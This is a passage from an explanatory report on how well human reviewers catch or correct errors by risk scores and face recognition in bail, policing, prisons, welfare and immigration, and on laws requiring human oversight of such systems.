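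Imai and his colleagues published the counts needed to apply the formula for mistakes. Without the score, 211 of 943 defendants were released and committed a new crime, and 494 were released and did not. With it, 202 of 948 were released and committed a new crime, and 503 were released and did not. Harmful releases fell by 1.1 percentage points and correct releases rose by 0.7, so mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The same calculation gives a rise in mistakes of about 0.8 points for missed court dates and two points for violent crime. All three changes are well within the range of chance.

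Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and also found no significant change in mistakes. This doesn't prove that the score made no difference, because a trial of this size could miss a modest improvement or harm. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout and might have learned from the printouts how the PSA weighs a criminal record, which would have made decisions in the two groups more alike.

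The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had always followed the recommendation. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, following the score alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the score, imposed cash bail in 25%. Following the score also would not have significantly reduced the number of harmful releases.

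Whether the judge's decisions were better than the score alone depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a harmful release. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, they were better even if an unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a harmful release. The researchers tried ratios from one-hundredth to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

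The researchers also gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to decide each case. It too set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, although any model would have lacked the information that the judge heard in court.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the development of the PSA, also helped fund the trial. There is little reason to suspect that its interest skewed the results in the PSA's favour, since they were not favourable.

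### The same score in Utah

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges disagreed with the PSA far more often, and in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The judges held no hearing before first deciding whether to release a defendant. They logged into an online system, where they read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and could search for the defendant's criminal history. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, they also received the PSA.

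The table compares the two trials. In the columns headed "no score", judges did not see the advice, so the figures show how often their decisions matched it anyway.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Cash bail despite advice to release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
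| Release despite advice against it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

The PSA gave similar advice in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah, recommending against simple release in a little over a third of cases. But before they saw any scores, Utah's judges set cash bail more than three times as often as Dane County's. The PSA therefore looked harsh in Wisconsin and lenient in Utah, and local custom mattered much more than the score did. In both places, seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the advice by about six percentage points.

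In Utah cases where the algorithmic advice was to release the defendant, judges who did not see the score released 20% of defendants, and judges who saw it released 28%. Those who saw the advice still rejected it 72% of the time, but seeing it increased releases in these cases by nearly two-fifths.

Judges often set bail for defendants whom the PSA would have released. Among such defendants whose judges did not see the score, 14.0% of those given bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. This suggests that the judges noticed signs of risk that the PSA missed. But most of the people given bail were not rearrested, and some of them may have spent part of the two years in jail, where the study could not count a new offence. Bail may also have changed how people behaved. Imai and his colleagues warn that these raw rates cannot show how often the judges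 were correct.

Their paper argues that a risk score answers the wrong question in any case. A score predicts what a defendant will do if released, whereas a judge also needs to know whether bail would change it. The paper sorts defendants into four types:

| Type of defendant | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
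| Backlash | No | Yes |

Bail prevents a crime only for "preventable" defendants. A conventional risk score groups them with "hopeless" defendants, because both would offend if released. The "backlash" type might include someone who loses a job while in jail and then steals. Nobody can tell for certain which type a defendant is, because the judge makes only one decision and nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

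The researchers could still estimate the average value of different ways of deciding by assuming they had accounted for everything that influenced both the judges and the outcomes. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the same files as the judges and there was no hearing where a defendant's manner could sway anyone.

The ranking of the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone depends on how much weight one gives to the harms of bail, crime and needless detention. In general, the more harm one attributes to bail, the better judges with the score look, because they set it less often. Data alone cannot settle how to weigh these harms. Suppose, for example, that the score leads judges to release 50 more defendants per thousand without bail, and that bail would have stopped five of them from committing a crime. The score is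 then worth having only if sparing ten people bail is worth more than preventing one crime.

### Which judges overrule well

A court average can hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well individual bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation.

They had to deal with selective labels without a trial like Dane County's. Researchers in this field often rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 20%, 22% and 24% of those released are rearrested. If the trend continued, a judge who released everyone would see 26% rearrested, or 26 in every 100 cases. The strictest judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of them are rearrested.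 The other 12 rearrests would be expected among the 30 people detained, had they been released.

Researchers can make the same kind of estimate for the people an algorithm would have released. If the algorithm's choice of 70 would have led to only 11 rearrests, the judge's departures from it led to more rearrests. The weak point is the extrapolation from 90% to 100%, which is more reliable if some of the court's judges release almost everyone.

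Angelova and her colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

*Man and machine* offers a way to think about this difference. Judges can be influenced by things that the data leave out. Some of these help to predict behaviour, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, while others are noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the better judges made more use of relevant information missing from the data and were less likely to overreact to very striking events. A shocking detail in a police report, for example, is hard to ignore but may do little to predict whether the defendant will return to court.

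These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. The algorithms' different thresholds for recommending bail instead of release may explain part of the contrast. An algorithm can rank defendants well but still perform badly if its threshold is in the wrong place, and Dane County's formula recommended bail much more often than the judge thought necessary. The studies also covered different courts and judges. Neither study supports a general conclusion that judges do better than algorithms, or the reverse.

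Overrides can also reflect a disagreement about aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Over time judges used the scores less, and the tool did not produce the public safety gains its designers had expected.

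Young people do reoffend more often, which is why age raises many risk scores. A judge may know this and still think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. Departing from the advice for that reason is not a prediction error, though the lenient sentence may lead to additional crime.

### Recommendations as cover

The wording of the advice may matter as much as the prediction behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

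Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public anger, and it helps if the judge can say that the official tool recommended release. The recommendation can therefore change the decision even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

This may partly explain why releases rose in Utah. The relative increase there was similar, although it covers all cases with advice to release, not only marginal ones. It also means that greater agreement with an algorithm does not show that a judge trusts its accuracy. The judge may have thought all along that a defendant was safe to release, but been unwilling to take all the blame for the decision.

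Judges may use this freedom unevenly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an earlier study by Albright of a Kentucky reform that tied a default bail decision to the risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. In Dane County, by contrast, the score had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. Tentative evidence suggested that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, but the data included only 400 women.

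### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors on the job comes from child protection. When someone phones a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied screeners who used a risk score while a technical fault was making some scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the advice when the score was wrong.

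A safeguard should produce this pattern, but Sele and Chugunova did not find it among participants who had only the information given to the model. A screener has also heard the caller's account, and can notice when a very low score does not fit a report of an injured toddler.

The fault may also have created errors that were easier to notice than most. If software misreads part of a family's history, the score can conflict with the file the screener has open. Ordinary prediction errors offer no such clue. If a family with an unremarkable file and a low score later harms a child, the screener will have had little reason to question that score. The study is therefore better evidence that people can catch malfunctions than that they can improve on a score working as intended.

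In another study of the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to nine points. Since discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County but widened one in Kentucky, any general claim that human review makes algorithms fairer or less fair needs to specify the reviewers.

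A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the agency made better decisions about individual children. As with bail, the agency learns much less about the families it chooses not to investigate.

### Two scores for the same applicant

All these studies test whether people decide better with advice than without it, or better than the advice alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* examines the narrower question of whether a decision would have changed if the software had happened to produce a different score, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes.

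Two equally good models can disagree about the same person. A selective American university had two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, but they gave different ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

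During the 2022 admissions season, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' ratings to show admissions officers for each of 19,545 applications. The officers did not know which model had produced the rating. The two ratings differed for 14,305 applicants, so chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower one. Nobody had to give an applicant a rating known to be worse, which would have been unethical.

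Seeing the higher rating increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the two ratings widened. It was also close to zero among applicants with a rating of 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of admission.

The researchers conclude that an arbitrary choice of model did not determine who got in, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an increase of one percentage point would raise such an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

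The result could mean that the officers ignored the ratings almost completely, in which case the university gained little from having them. It could also mean that they used the ratings sensibly, as a rough signal that deserved less weight than the essays and references. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the officers did not mechanically turn scores into decisions.

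The university had made it easy for them by presenting the rating as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, never as a recommendation, and by using no cut-off at any stage. Detectives who wrote "100% match" in a police file treated a score very differently.

### Why judges overrule and detectives did not

In the known wrongful arrests, one person after another accepted a wrong match. Judges, by contrast, often reject algorithmic advice, but many of those rejections are no better than following the advice.

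Some of this contrast comes from how the cases reached the public. A trial includes all decisions, good and bad, but nobody counts the face matches that detectives rightly reject.

A bail judge's job also differs from a detective's. A judge can form an opinion about a defendant without a score, and must make a decision whether or not the score is helpful. A detective with a face match often had no suspect until the software produced one. Rejecting the match then means going back to an unsolved case, which gives the detective a reason to accept it that a bail judge does not have.

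Fear of blame could also push judges and detectives in different directions. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but almost no one notices when a judge sets bail unnecessarily. This fits the results from Utah, where judges who had the score overrode it to set bail about eight times as often as they overrode it to release someone. It does not fit those from Dane County, where most overrides were lenient, so blame cannot be the whole explanation. A detective may feel safer approving the match.

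The largest difference between bail judges and detectives is in what they can find out. A judge will never learn what most of the people given bail would have done without it, so it is very hard for the judge to discover that their overrides are no better than chance, let alone improve them. A detective can check a face match before making the arrest, using evidence such as the bank records that eventually cleared Angela Lipps. The poor record of judges' overrides is therefore weak evidence that detectives would be bad at rejecting false matches.

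## How often officials overrule the systems they supervise

Few agencies run trials like Dane County's, but many can count how often their staff overrode the software. Auditors, campaigners and the agencies themselves have published override rates for policing, prisons, welfare and immigration. These rates alone cannot show whether review works, but some of the published records also show which decisions were wrong.

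### VioGén and victims of domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her a fixed series of questions and enters the answers in VioGén, a system launched in 2007. VioGén assigns a risk level, from no risk to extreme risk, and the officer may change it. Officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

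Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, says it offered the authorities a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place (Eticas, 2024). In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén. Only 35% of women knew their risk score, and a woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer that it is too low.

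The risk level determines how the police protect a woman. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time, while those with the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at their home. Officers also repeat the assessment at intervals that depend on the level, so a wrongly low score can delay the next chance to correct it.

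In 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid of Madrid as low risk. Police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection, according to a New York Times article republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband spent one night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died after a fire at her home. Her former partner had allegedly entered the home with his own key.

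Eticas found 71 women whose current or former partners killed them after VioGén gave the women a score of medium or lower, according to Australia's ABC News. ABC gives the period as 2003 to 2021, but the scores cannot date from before 2007, when VioGén began.

Some deaths like these would occur even with a good risk score, because killings are rare and most women receive the lower scores. Suppose police rate 1,000 women as high risk, of whom five are later killed, and 99,000 as lower risk, of whom ten are killed. Two-thirds of the deaths are in the lower-risk group, although women in the high-risk group were about 50 times as likely to be killed. Judging the officers would require knowing whether they had information in those ten cases that should have made them raise the score. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded Eticas, told ABC News that VioGén's engineers never received data on what happened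 to women after they were scored. If so, nobody could have learned from the deaths systematically.

The New York Times also reported that VioGén had reduced repeat attacks overall, so the 95% may partly reflect officers' reasonable trust in it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness. Eticas's figure predates that overhaul, so it is weak evidence of how officers treat the revised scores.

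### Agreement in Catalan prisons and Polish job centres

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend after release. Professionals make the final decision about parole and may disagree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reported, about 11 years after the tool was introduced, that their evaluation matches the tool's in the great majority of cases. Some 750 people used it every day at the time.

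Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. But similar accuracy alone would not produce such frequent agreement. Two assessors who each make the right yes-or-no forecast for 70% of prisoners will agree only 58% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. Agreement in the great majority of cases suggests that the professionals rely on much the same information as the tool, or that its answer influences them.

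*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, favours the second explanation and concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. If that is right, deference to RisCanvi may often help the prisoner, because the tool is more lenient than the officials. Its mistakes could then harm the victims of people who reoffend after release.

The quality of RisCanvi is also in dispute. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports an outside audit of its effectiveness and fairness, carried out with the human rights group Irídia. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the Catalan justice department cites a different audit, commissioned by the department in 2023, that found a "robust predictive capacity". Ara also describes a study by two academics who found mismatches in some predictions and wanted the department to reconsider its risk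 factors, rather than only move the threshold at which someone counts as risky.

In Poland, job centre officials rarely changed the results of their profiling software, even though many of them thought it was no use. The centres used it from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could get. A clerk interviewed each person, and the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total determined which of three categories the person was placed in. According to an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were placed in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where people had less chance of receiving assistance.

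Clerks could change the category the system assigned but seldom did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. An auditor who saw only the low override rate might have concluded that the clerks trusted the system.

The override rate also left out decisions that clerks could make earlier. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers, and a clerk could affect a person's category by choosing which one fit their account, without overriding anything. Officers who enter a woman's answers in VioGén have similar discretion. This discretion might correct for a crude questionnaire or bring in the official's prejudices, but either way the records would show that the official agreed with the computer.

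Polish clerks' reluctance to overrule the system was more serious because people had little other protection against being put in the wrong category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Some complained under administrative law anyway. The government eventually scrapped the system after the Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court.

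### The Home Office's immigration tool

Software can also make it more work for officials to reject a recommendation than to accept it. The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case staff should consider next and what action might be appropriate. It makes recommendations on matters such as deportation, the EU Settlement Scheme and immigration bail conditions.

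The campaign group Privacy International concluded from documents disclosed by the Home Office that officials must explain why they reject an automated recommendation, but not why they accept one. The documents, some of them redacted, include manuals for caseworkers and managers, a training guide and a data protection impact assessment, according to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). The group filed the complaint in August 2025 with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly reports that the group criticises features such as "design nudges" in its 94-page submission.

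The Home Office has described the tool, IPIC, differently. In a passage quoted by the regulator, the ICO, it said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for how many to accept or reject. It added that IPIC uses business rules to select and rank cases, involves no profiling and is "not an automated decision-making tool".

Without targets, officials have one less reason to accept a recommendation, but rejecting one takes just as long. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, and explaining a rejection takes an extra four minutes. Rejecting a quarter of them would add an hour of work. An official with a long queue might let doubtful recommendations through and object only to obvious mistakes.

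The Home Office could have a good reason to ask for explanations, because they could reveal which business rules produce bad recommendations. But if officials must explain only the recommendations they reject, an auditor would have no record of why they allowed an action. That record would matter more to someone whom the Home Office wrongly deports than an explanation of a rejection.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without a person

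Michigan's records allow a rarer comparison, between findings that a computer made alone and findings in which a person took part. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The computer resolved some cases itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later reviewed all 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the approximate numbers in the last column follow:

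| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Fraud findings with human involvement were correct much more often than those without it, but nearly 10,000 of them were still wrong. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the investigators, because the two groups of cases differed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with human involvement as ones that had included contact with the claimant. Claimants who answered the agency's questions could correct a mistake about their work or wages, a chance that people in the other group may not have had.

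The table also covers only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out the investigators' successes, the cases they closed after deciding that someone was innocent. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 suspicions referred to investigators were false, the same share as among the computer's own findings, and that the investigators kept every true one. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 730 of the false suspicions, an override rate of 73%. But if the computer had referred stronger cases, the investigators might have dismissed hardly any. The published figures are consistent with either possibility.

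Human review did little to protect people from a bad rule that staff had to follow. By May 2017, Michigan had reviewed 14,454 of the unemployment fraud cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks, so their claims for the last nine weeks would look fraudulent.

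The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging, and the state reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many of the reversals therefore came from a rule change rather than a closer reading of the files. In another 5%, the state found that it had not overpaid the person, so there could have been no fraud. An investigator could have caught those errors by checking the payments.

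The agency wrote that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. Finding fraud where there was no intent is still a serious error.

Many accounts give a higher error rate for MiDAS, 93%, including a University of Michigan (2024) explainer on the $20 million settlement that some of the accused received after nearly nine years. The figure comes from the state's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). If all of those cases were among the 40,195 in the final review, only about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. The first batch was evidently not typical, so 85% is the safer figure.

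### London's live face recognition trials

The Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. For the last six tests, researchers from the University of Essex sat with the officers reviewing the alerts and followed what happened on the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) therefore gives an outsider's account of both the decisions and their results, which agencies' own records often lack.

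The software compared passers-by with a watchlist and issued an alert when the similarity score reached 0.55. Officers in a control room, usually a van, compared the passer-by's picture with the one on the watchlist and decided whether the match was credible. If it was, colleagues nearby tried to stop the person and check their identity. The table counts an alert as rejected only if nobody tried to stop the person, and the number stopped excludes four people whom officers lost in the crowd.

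| Test | Alerts | Rejected | People stopped | Correct matches among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, two tests in 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 22 | 8 |

The police acted on 26 of the 42 alerts, or 62%. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

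Officers accepted the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. They first rejected a match in the third test, when the software linked a passer-by to a much older woman. At an early briefing, an officer had told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Officers also heard that an alert alone never established a match, but the praise for the technology may have made that warning easier to ignore. They became more willing to reject alerts as they gained experience, though the locations and equipment changed between tests.

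Some rejections were clearly correct because the software had matched people of different sexes. But nobody checked the identities of the people officers let go, so it is unknown how many of the 16 rejections were correct. Review prevented at most about half of the wrongful stops that police would have made by acting on every alert, and that figure assumes all 16 rejections were correct.

Two incidents show that reviewers also doubted correct matches. On 18 December, officers in the van were beginning to think an alert was wrong because of an apparent age difference, but a colleague had already left to stop the man, who proved to be wanted. In the last test, officers in the van rejected another match, but officers on the street acted on it anyway and it proved correct.

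The officers on the street had handheld devices that were supposed to provide a second check against mistakes. In the last test, they started at least five stops themselves, two of them correct and three wrong. They never declined a stop that officers in the van had approved, but they often went ahead after those officers had rejected the match. When the officers in the van disagreed with one another, their policy was also to intervene. Each extra reviewer therefore made a stop more likely.

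"Correct" in the table means that the software identified the right person. One of the eight was no longer wanted but was still on the watchlist, which was out of date. A reviewer could not have discovered this by comparing the two photographs.

### What the latest London figures add

The software now makes far fewer false matches. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that London's cameras produced 12 false alerts in 2025, while more than three million faces passed them. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Together these figures imply about 2,100 alerts in 2025, fewer than half of which led to the year's 1,010 arrests.

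The police often report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts at 0.0003% for the year to September 2025. The share of alerts that are false is more useful for judging reviewers, who see only the alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly matched in that period, and they arrested none of the ten. Eight of the ten were Black, though the force said the sample was very small.

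The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of its live facial recognition cameras, whose match threshold is now 0.64. The first four entries for January contain 33 alerts. Police classed all of them as true, including one they had not confirmed. They made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases, so a correct match can leave an officer with no reason to arrest anyone.

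The record has no column for alerts that operators in the van rejected, so readers can see whether police judged the software to be right but not what the operators contributed. The force also classifies its own alerts, whereas outsiders watched the earlier trials. False alerts were so rare in 2025 that an operator who approved every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time, but doing so in 2018 and 2019 would have been wrong in most cases.

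A low number of false alerts does not show that the cameras are useful, either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology.

None of these figures covers searches of stored images, the kind used in most of the known wrongful arrests. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know the results of such searches were intelligence rather than evidence. Others did not always look for enough corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. These findings resemble the failures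 in the American cases, but they are too imprecise to give an override rate.

### How to interpret an override rate

Combined with an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, an override rate sets a limit on how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If they override a share *r* of all outputs, and a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, then

*share of errors corrected* ≤ *r* / *e*

Officers using VioGén changed 5% of its scores. If 20% of the scores were wrong, the officers corrected at most a quarter of the errors, which would suggest that they deferred to the system. If only 1% were wrong, at least four out of five changes were mistakes, which would suggest that the officers interfered with an accurate system.

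A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Operators in the London trials rejected 38% of alerts and should have rejected more. If operators had rejected the same share in 2025, they would have turned away about 800 correct matches. High rates can also hide prejudice. An official who raises only foreigners' risk scores may override as often as a colleague who corrects real errors. Kentucky's judges departed from lenient defaults more often for Black defendants. An agency therefore needs to record the direction of each override and whom it affected.

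The time spent on each case can reveal reviews too short to include a real check. An officer who approves a VioGén score seconds after it appears cannot have weighed it against anything the woman said outside the questionnaire. But time is only a rough guide, since an operator can correctly reject a match between a man and a woman at a glance, and someone who spends ten minutes on a case may have been interrupted.

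Agencies also need to check whether the overrides were right. This is easiest when evidence such as a fingerprint or a payslip can settle the matter. Forecasts, including those used in bail decisions, are harder to check. For example, if police guard a woman's house, nobody learns whether she would have been attacked without the guard.

Since most outputs go through unchanged, most of the missed errors will be among the approvals. An agency can look for them by having a second person review a random sample of approvals without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If 5% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 cases.

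The sample has to be random, or the agency may get a misleading figure like Michigan's 93%. The second reviewer also needs independent information. For a VioGén score, that means what the woman said, rather than the completed questionnaire.

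## What laws and courts accept as human review

Few laws make agencies measure whether their reviewers catch errors. Most require only that a person take part in the decision, though they differ in how much that person has to do. One test of these rules is whether a detective would satisfy them by comparing two photographs, agreeing with the software that they show the same person, and asking for a warrant. The Fargo detective in the Angela Lipps case did roughly this.

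### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight, and sorts them by the type of oversight.

| What the policy asks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
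| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of face recognition |

Green argues that none of these approaches works. A limit on "solely" automated decisions does not affect most of the disputed systems, because courts, police forces and welfare agencies already have a person make the final decision. An agency that has no such person can avoid the limit by adding someone to approve the output. Many of these laws also let people ask a human to reconsider an automated decision, but only after it has harmed them, and many people will not know how to ask.

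Giving officials discretion assumes they can tell when to use it. Green cites research in which people overruled good advice and followed bad advice. Much of this research is similar to the experiments on risk scores described earlier.

The policies that require "meaningful" input do not define the term precisely. They generally require reviewers to have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that most reviewers already have that authority, that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and that automation bias persists even after training.

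Green's other objection is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. Because it worried about the score's errors and biases, it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court did not trust COMPAS to influence a sentence, he argues, it should not have let judges consult it.

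Oversight rules also let agencies and companies take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the person using it. After Robert Williams's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief and the companies behind the city's face recognition system blamed the investigators. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use the system.

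### Replies to Green and his alternative

*Better together?* (2025), by the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi of KU Leuven in Belgium, gives reasons for human oversight that do not all depend on catching errors. A person, unlike software, can be held liable for a decision. A person can also respond to someone's circumstances, as a teacher might after learning that a failing student looks after younger siblings. The scholars accept that reviewers may defer to the software or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but they think regulators can still reasonably prefer having a reviewer to having none.

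American law often protects officers who make mistakes, which weakens the liability argument in policing. The argument about circumstances is stronger for sentencing or welfare than for a face match, where the only question is whether the suspect is the person in the video.

There is also some evidence that reviewers do better than Green's summary suggests. The Dane County judge set unnecessary bail less often than if the judge had followed the risk score, and call screeners noticed when a technical fault had produced wrong scores. Green himself mentions the call screeners as an exception.

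A more important limitation is that Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces an output. Experiments on face matching mostly support Green's pessimism about this kind of oversight, such as a detective comparing two photographs, but his definition leaves out a detective who spends a day finding out where the suspect was. Most of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, which nobody can check in this way before acting on them.

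Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than leaving the decision to the algorithm alone. The main check would move to when an agency decides whether to adopt a tool. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human review works and that staff decide better with the tool than without it. It could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. Green favours banning police use of face recognition.

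Under this system, West Fargo's police would have had to show, before paying for access, that detectives could reliably reject lookalikes returned by Clearview. The passport officers' results suggest that this would have been difficult, so the detective might never have received Lipps's name. But the proposal works only if whoever approves the tool reads the evidence carefully, and a city council that wants to look tough on crime could approve a tool on the basis of a weak report.

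### Europe's limits on "solely" automated decisions

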